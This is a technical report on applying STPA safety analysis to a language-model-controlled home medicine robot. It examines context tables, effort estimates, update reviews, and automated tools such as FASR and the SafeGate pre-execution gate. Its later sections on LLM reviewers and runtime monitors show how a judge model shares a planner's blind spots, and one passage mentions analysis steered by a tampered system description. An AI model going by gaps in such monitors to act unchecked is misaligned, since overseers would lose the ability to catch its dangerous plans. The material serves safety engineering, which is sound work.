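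One row appears to be wrong. When people and objects are far away and every signal is normal, the table marks failing to stop as hazardous, yet it also marks stopping as a needless interruption. An analyst who filled in all 960 rows would have many more chances to make such mistakes.

A full STPA would have to cover several more controllers. Adriaensen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes substantial time and staff, but argue that any thorough safety analysis does. They think checking every combination for every controller would require a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states.

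Teams can save some labour by reusing earlier work. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023) lists losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems, drawn from analyses of a collaborative robot and an autonomous mobile robot. Another team could start from that list in the first step. The paper also reports differences between applying STPA to a new system and to an existing one. For a home robot already on sale, one likely difference is that the manufacturer would have to correct any flaws in thousands of finished machines.

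### The hours that Google has recorded

Google's figures concern software and a management programme, so they are only a rough guide to how long it would take to analyse a robot. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes an analysis of a planned program for adding road closures to Google Maps. The first session lasted an hour and a half and found three gaps in the design. The whole analysis took five engineers a combined total of about 27 hours and found seven design flaws. That time included correcting the flaws, which took little effort because nobody had built the program yet.

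One of the flaws resembles the problems of a planner that receives no feedback. The program was to compare each new file of road closures with the previous one and add any changes to the map. Its designers had assumed that the previous file always matched the map. Suppose a closure for a parade appeared in the second file but the program failed to add it. The third file would also contain the closure, so the program would find no change and would not try again. Google Maps would then direct drivers through the parade.

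The team took a little under four hours per flaw. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, estimates that they analysed only about 20% of the control structure. Multiplying the 27 hours by five would not give a reliable figure for the whole, because the total includes repairs and the team may have started with the part that worried them most. Klein also claims that the analysis saved months of rework, but this is hard to verify because nobody knows how many of the flaws the engineers would have found later by other means.

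Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, give similar figures for a Google programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or roughly 50 hours of work in total. The analysis led them to recommend stronger support from senior managers and better feedback on the training materials. Ram and Holthaus call the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

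Google engineers report that STPA took "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" for some of the company's most complex systems, in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. They consider this relatively little effort because the analyses found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to harm. None of these accounts compares STPA with another method on the same system, and all come from people who promote STPA within Google.

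The hours also leave out the time people need to learn the method. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day class on control structures was too short for participants to become skilled at drawing them. Google later offered a three-day workshop on all the steps. Only about half of those who registered for the first workshop came, and most people who attended a workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems. A robot manufacturer without an experienced analyst would also have to pay to train or hire one.

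Holthaus says a typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes. The medicine robot's is smaller, with three controllers at the top and the robot's body, the medicine containers and the room below them. Most of the work would be identifying the contexts in which each command is dangerous.

### Tables that list every context

The medicine robot's grid gives only the first context the analyst thought of for each type of UCA. Thomas proposes a more systematic search using context tables, which list every combination of the conditions that affect whether a command is safe.

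Thomas's example is the command to open a train's doors. The conditions are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the doors are next to a platform. Three conditions with two values each give eight contexts. He covers them in five rows by writing "doesn't matter" where a condition makes no difference. For example, if there is an emergency and the train has stopped, the doors should open whether or not there is a platform. For the case where the controller does not give the command, he adds a fourth condition, whether somebody is in the doorway. That gives 16 contexts, which he also covers in five rows.

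Some rows reveal a conflict in the design. If there is a fire on a moving train, opening the doors could let passengers fall out, but keeping them closed could trap passengers with the fire. Thomas suggests designing the train so that passengers can move to another car. An analyst who considered the fire and the train's motion separately could miss this conflict.

For the medicine robot, suppose that four conditions determine whether the planner should order a handover:

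| Condition | Possible values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Awake, asleep | 2 |
| The box | Right, wrong, not known | 3 |
| Today's dose | Not taken, taken, not known | 3 |
| The user's hand | Ready, not ready | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers of values gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 contexts. The analyst has to consider both giving and not giving the command in each context, so the full table has 72 rows. Thomas also asks whether a command would be hazardous if the controller gave it too early or too late. This adds two judgements to each of the 36 rows in which the planner gives the command, making 144 in total for one command.

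The value "not known" describes a gap in the planner's process model rather than an actual state. Without it, each condition would have two values and there would be 16 contexts. The 20 contexts it adds are worth including for this robot because the planner should respond to an unknown dose by finding someone to ask.

Many of the 72 rows have the same answer for the same reason. If the user is asleep, for example, the planner should not order a handover whatever the box contains. Combining such rows reduces the table to 11:

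| Command | Context | Contexts covered | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | The user is asleep | 18 | Yes |
| Given | The user is awake, but their hand is not ready | 9 | Yes |
| Given | The user is ready, but the box is wrong or not known | 6 | Yes |
| Given | The user and box are right, but the user has taken the dose | 1 | Yes |
| Given | The user and box are right, but nobody knows about the dose | 1 | Yes, it may be a second dose |
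| Given | The user and box are right, and the user has not taken the dose | 1 | No |
| Not given | The user has taken the dose | 12 | No |
| Not given | Nobody knows about the dose | 12 | Depends on the medicine |
| Not given | The user has not taken the dose, but the box is wrong or not known | 8 | No, but the robot must find the right box |
| Not given | The box is right and the user has not taken the dose, but they are asleep or their hand is not ready | 3 | Not yet, if the dose can wait |
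| Not given | The box is right, the user has not taken the dose, and they are awake with a hand ready | 1 | Yes, they miss a dose |

The planner should order the handover in only one of the 36 contexts. The short table is easier to review than the full one, but each combined row depends on a judgement. The row for a user who is asleep or not ready is correct only if the medicine can wait. If a delay would be dangerous, the robot should wake the user or call somebody, and the analyst would have to split the row again.

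Deleting rows is riskier than combining them. A sleeping person's hand can lie open on the blanket, and the robot's camera may well classify it as ready. An analyst who deleted the nine contexts in which the user is asleep and their hand is ready, as impossible, would miss this case. The combined row for a sleeping user still covers it.

### From 720 rows to 1,440

The medicine robot has ten control actions. If each had a table of the same size, the analysis would have 10 × 72 = 720 rows. Adding one yes-or-no condition, whether a child or pet is within reach, would double the total to 1,440. If each row took two minutes, a figure used only for illustration, completing the tables would take 48 hours instead of 24. The analyst would still have to work out the causes of each UCA.

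These totals are upper bounds for the conditions chosen, because many of the conditions are irrelevant to particular commands. For example, the low-level controller can drive the base over the user's foot whether or not the user has taken their tablet, so the table for driving the base doesn't need the dose condition. If only two yes-or-no conditions matter to a command, its table has eight rows instead of 72. An analyst can usually remove irrelevant conditions before writing out the combinations, by asking which hazard each condition could affect.

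Combining rows also limits how much the table grows when a condition is added. If a child is within reach, a safe handover becomes dangerous because the child might take the tablets, so that row splits in two. The row in which the user misses a dose also splits, because the child's presence gives the robot a reason to wait. The other nine rows stay the same if their answers do not depend on the child. The short table then grows from 11 rows to 13, while the full table for the handover grows from 72 to 144.

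However, more than 1,440 contexts could matter in a home. The safety of driving the base also depends on whether somebody is leaning on the robot, lying on its route or standing in front of its wheels, and the handover table includes none of these conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 contexts for one command, and 20 give more than a million. A context table ensures that the analyst considers every combination of the listed conditions, but it doesn't help the analyst find missing ones.

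Thomas takes the conditions from the hazards defined in the first step, so an analyst who defines only hazards to the user might never add a column for the child.

### Requests that nobody has listed

The York cobot receives components for a known process. A person at home may ask a robot to "tidy up before my sister comes", and the robot must then decide what to move, where to put it and when to stop. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes autonomous systems as having objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. People generally fill in missing details well, but developers of such systems hand these decisions to a machine.

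An analyst therefore can't list every task in advance. A robot with ten skills could in principle put together a million different six-step plans. Most would make no sense, but the analyst would still need a way to find the sensible ones that are dangerous. Each kind of task also introduces its own conditions. Tidying depends on what the objects are and who needs them, and cooking depends on what is hot.

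An analyst can reduce the work by analysing the robot's reusable skills instead of its tasks. The analyst examines "hand over" once and applies the result whenever a plan includes that skill. For example, analysing 50 household tasks, each with six commands and 72 rows per command, would take 21,600 rows, whereas analysing ten skills with 72 rows each would take 720. A new task that used only existing skills would add no rows.

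The skill tables need to include the object as well as the action. A cup is safe to hand over in contexts where a knife or a box of tablets is not, so "hand over" needs conditions such as whether the object is hot, sharp or a medicine. This makes each table larger, but the robot can use the same table for a kettle and a cup of tea.

The shortcut misses hazards that arise from the plan as a whole. Suppose the user says, "Clear the floor so I don't trip." The robot picks up everything beside the armchair, including the user's walking stick, and puts it in a cupboard. It picks up, carries and places the stick safely, but the user later gets up without it and falls. An analysis of the three skills could easily miss this hazard, because the danger depends on where the stick ends up and what the user will need next.

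This accident also falls outside the medicine robot's six hazards. One covers a person who relies on the robot for balance, but none covers a person who has lost their usual walking aid. Before allowing the robot to tidy, the analyst would have to return to the first step and add a hazard.

Other dangers arise across several tasks. The robot might bring two medicines at different times. Each is in the right box and due, but they are dangerous together. Or it might turn on a burner for one request and then leave the kitchen for another. Lesage says an analyst may miss dangers like these when dividing a system into parts.

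The analyst could recover some of these hazards by recording what each skill leaves behind, such as a burner left on or an object that someone can no longer reach, and then checking which skills could make that dangerous. Ten skills make 100 ordered pairs, counting a skill followed by itself, which is much less work to check than a million plans. This check could still miss a dangerous sequence of three or more steps. A manufacturer could also restrict the planner to kinds of task that the team has analysed as a whole, but the robot would then have to refuse some ordinary requests.

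### When an update means starting again

Home robots are likely to receive new software after people have bought them. An update rarely makes the whole analysis useless, because the four steps depend on different facts about the robot. The following table applies that reasoning to the medicine robot:

| Change | What probably still holds | What the analyst has to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model uses the same skills and receives the same information | Hazards, control structure and UCAs | Causes of the planner's UCAs, and all tests of the planner |
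| The manufacturer retrains the low-level controller | Hazards, control structure and UCAs | Causes involving force, timing and balance, and tests of movement |
| The planner gains access to a record of doses | Hazards and most UCAs | The control structure, and scenarios in which the record is wrong |
| The robot learns to take tablets out of the box | UCAs for the other commands | Hazards, and the contexts and causes for the new command |
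| A grandchild moves in | The robot's commands | Hazards, and every context in which a child's presence matters |

An order to hand over a second dose is dangerous whichever language model gives it, so replacing the model doesn't change the UCA. But with the new model, the order may have a different cause, which the existing safeguards might not cover.

Even this limited review can become a burden. The planner's four commands account for 12 filled cells in the grid. At the cobot analysis's rate of 2.6 causes for each UCA, the team would have about 31 causes to review after each new model. With monthly updates, that is about 370 reviews a year, plus repeating the tests.

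A change that looks small can also affect more of the analysis than expected. If the new language model remembers earlier conversations, the planner's process model may include a dose that the user mentioned yesterday, and the planner could mistake it for today's. The skills and sensors are unchanged, but the analyst now has to consider how old the information is. If another company hosts the language model, the robot's manufacturer would need to ensure that the company does not replace the model before the team has reviewed the new one.

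To see what an update affects, the team needs a record that links each cause to its UCA, command, hazard and loss. Lesage recommends such links for this reason. A wrong link, like the one between the cobot's release command and the causes of a bad grab, could send the team to the wrong part of the analysis. *STPA enabled safety assessment in the architecting of complex systems* adds that when a manual analysis leads to a design change, nothing guarantees that engineers will update the design correctly. If they don't, the team could be reviewing a control structure that no longer matches the robot.

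*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) examines a way to keep safety evidence current. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Developers revise a dynamic safety case as the system and its surroundings change. Buysse and colleagues consider the approach promising but say it still has few practical applications.

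Changes in the household are harder to track than software updates, because the manufacturer may never learn about them. When a grandchild moves in, the robot's software stays the same, but every handover of medicine now needs a check for the child. The owner would have to report the change or the robot would have to detect it, so the analyst should include that feedback in the control structure before the robot is sold.

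## Software that does part of the analysis

Much of an STPA is repetitive. The analyst combines conditions, writes similar sentences and revisits them after every update. Researchers have tried three ways to automate some of this. A program can calculate the UCAs from a formal model of the machine, a language model can draft them for an engineer to review, or the robot can analyse each request for hazards before acting on it.

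### Calculating UCAs from a model

*FASR*, published in May 2026, presents a tool of the same name that identifies UCAs automatically. Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025) outlines the procedure. The engineer draws the critical parts of the system in SysML, a standard notation for engineering diagrams. FASR translates the drawing into TLA+, a mathematical language that describes a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called Fortis analyses how robust the model is. FASR then sorts the results, and any UCAs appear in the engineer's drawing software.

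*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) defines robustness for a system C that satisfies a safety property P in its normal environment E, written C‖E ⊨ P. The system is robust against a deviation that changes E to E′ if C‖E′ ⊨ P still holds. Its overall robustness is the largest set of deviations it can withstand. Checking every set in turn is impractical, since even 20 possible deviations make 2²⁰ sets, or more than a million. *Fortis* (Zhang, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) presents the program that automates the calculation from C, E and P.

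FASR applies this idea to a controller's commands. A deviation is any departure from the intended commands, and a deviation that can violate the safety property is an unsafe control action (UCA).

The case study is an aircraft's Braking System Control Unit, the kind of computer that also appears in the STPA handbook's running example. A much simpler model, invented for this report, shows how one search can produce all four types of UCA. The model records whether the aircraft is taking off or landing, whether it is fast or slow, and whether the brakes are on. The safety property is that the brakes never come on during a fast takeoff and that the aircraft is slow within four steps of touchdown.

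| Departure from the intended commands | What happens in the model | Type of UCA |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never brakes after touchdown | The aircraft is still fast after four steps | Not given |
| The controller brakes during a fast takeoff | The brakes come on when they must not | Given |
| The controller first brakes three steps after touchdown | The aircraft is still fast after four steps | Too late |
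| The controller releases the brakes after one step | The aircraft is still fast after four steps | Stopped too soon |

*FASR* describes its identification of UCAs as "complete", but it can be complete only for the model and property that the engineer supplies. The simple model above doesn't include the runway's surface condition, so even an exhaustive search would not find a UCA whose context is a wet runway.

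An omission from the model can also make an unsafe design look safe. Suppose an engineer models the medicine robot with a condition, dose_taken, that becomes true only when the robot hands over a box. The search would find UCA 4, a handover after the user has taken today's dose. But the model leaves out doses that don't come from the robot, so a planner that kept a record of its own deliveries would pass every check. The engineer would have a formal proof of safety for a robot that still gives a second dose after the daughter's visit.

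In principle, this approach suits a language-model planner in one respect. The search requires a description of which commands the planner can give and what they do, but not of how it chooses between them. This helps because nobody can read a trained controller's decision rule.

The engineer still has to write the model. *FSTPA-I*, a formal version of STPA from 2013, required the engineer to specify the system's variables, the values they can take and the timing of each command. Doing so takes much the same judgement as choosing the columns of a context table.

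Nine people with varying experience of STPA and formal methods tried FASR. Most considered it a useful aid, and they suggested improvements to make it usable for more systems and analysts. Their opinions don't show how many hours the tool saves once the engineer has built the model.

### Drafts by language models

A language model can start from an ordinary description of the system, so the engineer does not need to write a formal model. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried this with ChatGPT on a car's automatic emergency brake and on a system that manages electricity demand, and compared the results with published analyses by human experts.

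The experts tested three ways of working with ChatGPT. In the simplest, they asked for the whole analysis in one request, and ChatGPT found some new UCAs but missed some that human experts had found. In the second, they asked for one step at a time without questioning the answers, and ChatGPT found all the UCAs in the published analyses and more. In the third, which gave the best results, they reviewed each answer and used their own knowledge to write the next question.

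That arrangement also took the most time. Qi and colleagues estimated the time from the number of exchanges and the experts' work between them, and rated the three ways low, middle and high. The ratings compare the three only with each other, so they don't show whether ChatGPT saved time over an expert working alone.

For 38 commands in the electricity system, the researchers asked ChatGPT for UCAs in three ways. The share of correct answers was 9.2 percentage points higher with a prompt that spelled out the parts of a UCA than with a plain question. But that prompt produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. An engineer who wants fewer wrong entries may therefore get a less thorough list.

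Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, leave the first two steps to people. Their software gives GPT-4o a picture of the control structure, the losses and hazards, and some examples, and asks for UCAs or loss scenarios. They say that two earlier evaluations of other methods had found about half of the outputs correct, or fewer. For the aircraft brake in the STPA handbook, annotators familiar with STPA judged GPT-4o's output as follows:

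| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The near-perfect score for loss scenarios reflects the annotators' standards more than GPT-4o's performance. The list of hazards in the prompt mixed those of the aircraft with examples from other machines, including a satellite and a nuclear power station. As a result, 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards of the other machines, such as a satellite communication error that prevents scientific data collection. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. Another scenario was only that structural failure of a wing results in loss of airframe integrity, which restates the hazard without explaining any command.

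The UCA score is more credible, but the test was easy. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook, which is public, in training. The second UCA it produced, in which the automatic brake comes on during the takeoff roll, is almost the same as the handbook's example. The scores also cover only what GPT-4o wrote, so a list of 50 UCAs could be 78% useful and still omit the most dangerous one.

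The software did better at a more clerical task, deciding which hazards can lead to which losses. By the reported accuracy figures, it agreed with the handbook on about 66 of 75 pairs, and in the other nine it added a link that the handbook does not include. At least one of these looks like an oversight in the handbook, which does not link needless radiation exposure of a non-patient to physical injury of a non-patient. Someone maintaining the records of a home robot's analysis could use this check to find missing links, though they would have to dismiss some false ones. Raeisdanaei and colleagues say the software saves time, but they did not measure how much.

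In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose a modified STPA for everyday products that contain machine learning, and demonstrate it on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With GPT-4o's help, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. GPT-4o then merged the hazards into 50, with a person supervising.

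The few minutes do not include the time people need to read the output. If an engineer spent one minute on each of the 1,159 hazards, the review would take about 19 hours. Even after merging, 50 hazards remain, at least five times the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Several, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features rather than dangerous system states. Hong and colleagues treat the output as ideas for developers to choose from, and explored only three of the 50 hazards further. Their example includes recommendations of trails in hazardous conditions, which they say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. The example illustrates the method but does not test it, so it gives no rate of wrong or missing hazards.

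### An STPA of the analysis tool

A program that drafts a safety analysis can contribute to an accident, for example by inventing a safety standard or omitting a dangerous command. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) therefore applies STPA to such a program. The controllers in the study include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer. One unsafe control action is sending out a report while the checks still show errors. Others involve an unlogged call to the model and an analysis steered by a tampered description of the system.

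They derived 29 rules for their own tool from this analysis. Twenty-one concern the content of an analysis, such as covering all four types of UCA and not inventing standards. The other eight concern the supporting software, such as recording which version of the model produced each result.

The tool uses a conventional program, rather than the language model, to list every combination of controller, command and type of UCA. The program creates an empty slot for each combination, and the model must either fill it or explain why it does not apply. The medicine robot's ten commands would produce 40 slots, the same number as in the grid. Eight further checks look for faults such as vague wording, and might flag the constraint that the robot must not stop "abruptly". The tool withholds the PDF report until the errors are gone or the engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block.

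The slots ensure coverage only of the controllers and commands that the language model has already put in the control structure. On three conventional systems, a car brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, GPT-4o averaged 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. More UCAs are not necessarily better, but the wide range shows that an analysis can fill every slot and still be incomplete. With another model, DeepSeek V3, eight answers were cut short and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log shows that they were cut short, but an engineer who read only the table could mistake a missing answer for a harmless command.

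Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether the rules change the tool's behaviour. They wrote 20 requests designed to prompt mistakes, such as fabricating a citation or dropping a type of UCA, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The 21 rules on content raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is good evidence that specific rules reduce such mistakes, but it does not show how many of the 183 UCAs a safety engineer would accept.

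The evidence that the tool can discover its own rules is weaker. When two strong models analysed the tool, their output covered all eight rules about the machinery, while two weaker models covered three. But both pairs had the full set of rules in their prompt, including those eight. In another run with no rules in the prompt, the weaker pair covered six, so the models can find many of these dangers unaided. All these counts come from a keyword search. A language model that judged the same output agreed only modestly with the search, with a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

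### Checking a request before the robot acts

A third approach postpones part of the analysis until someone speaks to the robot, so that nobody has to list every household task in advance. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* presents SafeGate, which takes this approach. Its language model looks for hazards at three levels. The task level uses only the words of the request, the environment level adds the room, and the user level adds the robot's information about the person. Each level has four categories of hazard, which makes 12 cells in total.

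The following table is an illustration, not output from SafeGate. It shows what the 12 cells might contain if the user of the medicine robot said "bring my medicine".

| Category | Task | Environment | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Tablets are harmful in the wrong amount | The robot's route passes close to the user's feet | The user is unsteady and may fall while reaching |
| Psychological | The request reveals private health information | A visitor could see the box | Repeated questions may embarrass a forgetful user |
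| Operational | "My medicine" does not identify a box | Several boxes match | The user cannot read the label to confirm the choice |
| Consequential: harm from the result of the action | The user may swallow the wrong tablet later | The robot may leave a box where nobody is in charge of it | The user may already have taken today's dose |

The language model also marks which unknown facts about the person are critical. It is instructed not to assume that an unknown fact is safe. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template in a human-written library based on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. Each template contains conditions that would prevent the hazard.

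SafeGate uses fixed rules, not the language model, to make the final decision. It rejects a request involving a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. It defers if it cannot determine whether a severe hazard is preventable, if a hazard has no template, if a critical fact is missing or if the model's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain. Otherwise it authorises the request.

For "bring my medicine", the outcome depends on the last cell in the table. If the language model marks today's dose as a critical unknown, SafeGate asks, "Have you taken your tablet today?" The user has forgotten the daughter's visit and says no. SafeGate adds the answer to the user's profile and analyses the request again. With no critical unknown left, it can authorise the second dose. If the model doesn't list the dose as unknown, SafeGate may authorise the request without asking.

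If a hazard has no template, SafeGate prompts the user to create one. An engineer may be able to do this, but it is a lot to expect of someone with poor eyesight who wants the robot to bring their tablets.

SafeGate's developers tested its decisions on a benchmark of 230 written requests, using GPT-4o for the hazard analysis. They compared SafeGate with two language models that decided directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robots against safety rules.

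| Method | Safe requests authorised | Unsafe requests authorised | Ambiguous requests deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

Neither SafeGate nor GPT-4o on its own authorised any of the 100 unsafe requests. SafeGate blocked far fewer safe requests than GPT-4o, but it also deferred on far fewer of the requests where asking was the correct response. The developers say that it authorised ambiguous requests it could resolve by reasoning, but the results don't show how many of those decisions were right. The lower deferral rate is the most worrying figure for the medicine robot, because "bring my medicine" is an ambiguous request.

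SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous requests in a simulated home, including ten that lacked essential information. But the test contained no safe requests, so a program that refused everything would have scored the same.

After authorising a request, SafeGate turns the templates into a contract for the task. It checks the plan against the contract, then checks the relevant conditions before and after each action. These checks can stop an unsafe command that authorisation missed, such as a handover to a sleeping user, if a template covers sleep and the robot can detect it.

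Unlike STPA, SafeGate has no control structure and does not examine each controller's commands in turn, so it covers the four types of UCA unevenly. It is best suited to the second type, a command that is dangerous in its context. It can easily miss the first type, a needed command that is not given, because it may have nothing to check. For example, if the user forgets to ask for a dose that is due, the analysis never begins. If the user withdraws a request and the planner does not cancel it, each remaining action may still satisfy the contract.

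For the third type, the checks can enforce the order of actions but may miss a change that occurs between two checks. For the fourth, checks before and after an action do not help while the arm is pressing on someone during the action. When SafeGate detects a violation, it halts the robot and rejects all later actions. This prevents the planner from continuing, but an arm that is pressing on the user needs to draw back as well as halt.

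A runtime check can instead take its rules from an STPA. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) proposes a safety supervisor that does this for mobile robots at Amazon. The supervisor was still in development when he presented it in March 2026.

### When the planner and the reviewer miss the same danger

When one language model reviews another's plan, both may lack the same knowledge. SafeGate's decision rules always give the same answer for the same input, but they receive only the hazards and unknowns that the language model reports. If the model doesn't know that two medicines are dangerous together, for example, it won't report that hazard to the rules.

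In the kitchen tests by Torres-Fonseca and colleagues, the planner and the judge were copies of the same model. Having the judge review the planner's work might have prevented many of the 55 failures in which the judge recognised the hazard, but none of the 43 in which neither copy did.

Using two different models may help, though the results from Tetteh and colleagues suggest it helps less than one might hope. When their tool analysed itself, Claude Opus 4.8 missed four of the 21 rules on content and Claude Sonnet 4 missed five. If their omissions had been independent, we would expect them to share about one (4 × 5 ÷ 21 = 0.95), but they shared three. We would expect such an overlap if the models tended to miss the same rules, although the numbers are small, both models come from Anthropic, and some rules may be hard for the keyword search to detect. A vote between models can show an engineer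 where they disagree, but it can't reveal a danger that all of them have missed.

All these drafting methods keep a person involved, and Qi and colleagues give the clearest argument for doing so. A language model can supply risks that are familiar from standards and the literature but that an analyst may overlook. Other risks are new or specific to one machine, and only an expert on that machine is likely to know them. Qi and colleagues got their best results by combining the model and the expert, which supports their argument, although some risks will be unknown to both.

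Human reviewers are better at finding errors in a model's draft than at noticing what it left out. The annotators in the study by Raeisdanaei and colleagues identified 11 of the 50 UCAs as useless or wrong, so the review was necessary. But they also accepted the satellite scenarios, and nobody asked them to list what was missing. Engineers could reduce this problem by writing their own UCAs before reading the model's draft. This would save less time, but the draft could no longer limit what they thought of.

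Conventional checks, such as the slots in Tetteh and colleagues' tool, are useful because they don't depend on what the language model knows. The model may omit a late handover, but the program will still create a slot for it. The program cannot check whether the answer in the slot is true or whether the model has identified the right context. SafeGate's templates also hold knowledge that people have written down, but the language model has to report a hazard before SafeGate can match it to a template.

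A manufacturer could measure how often the planner and reviewer miss the same dangers instead of assuming that their errors are independent. Suppose engineers prepare 100 dangerous plans, and the planner and reviewer each miss the danger in 20. If their errors were independent, both would miss the danger in about four plans. If both miss it in 15, the reviewer catches only five of the planner's 20 mistakes, although it catches 80 of the 100 dangers overall. The engineers should draw some of the test cases from accident reports and visits to real homes, because a language model writing all the cases would leave out dangers it can't identify.
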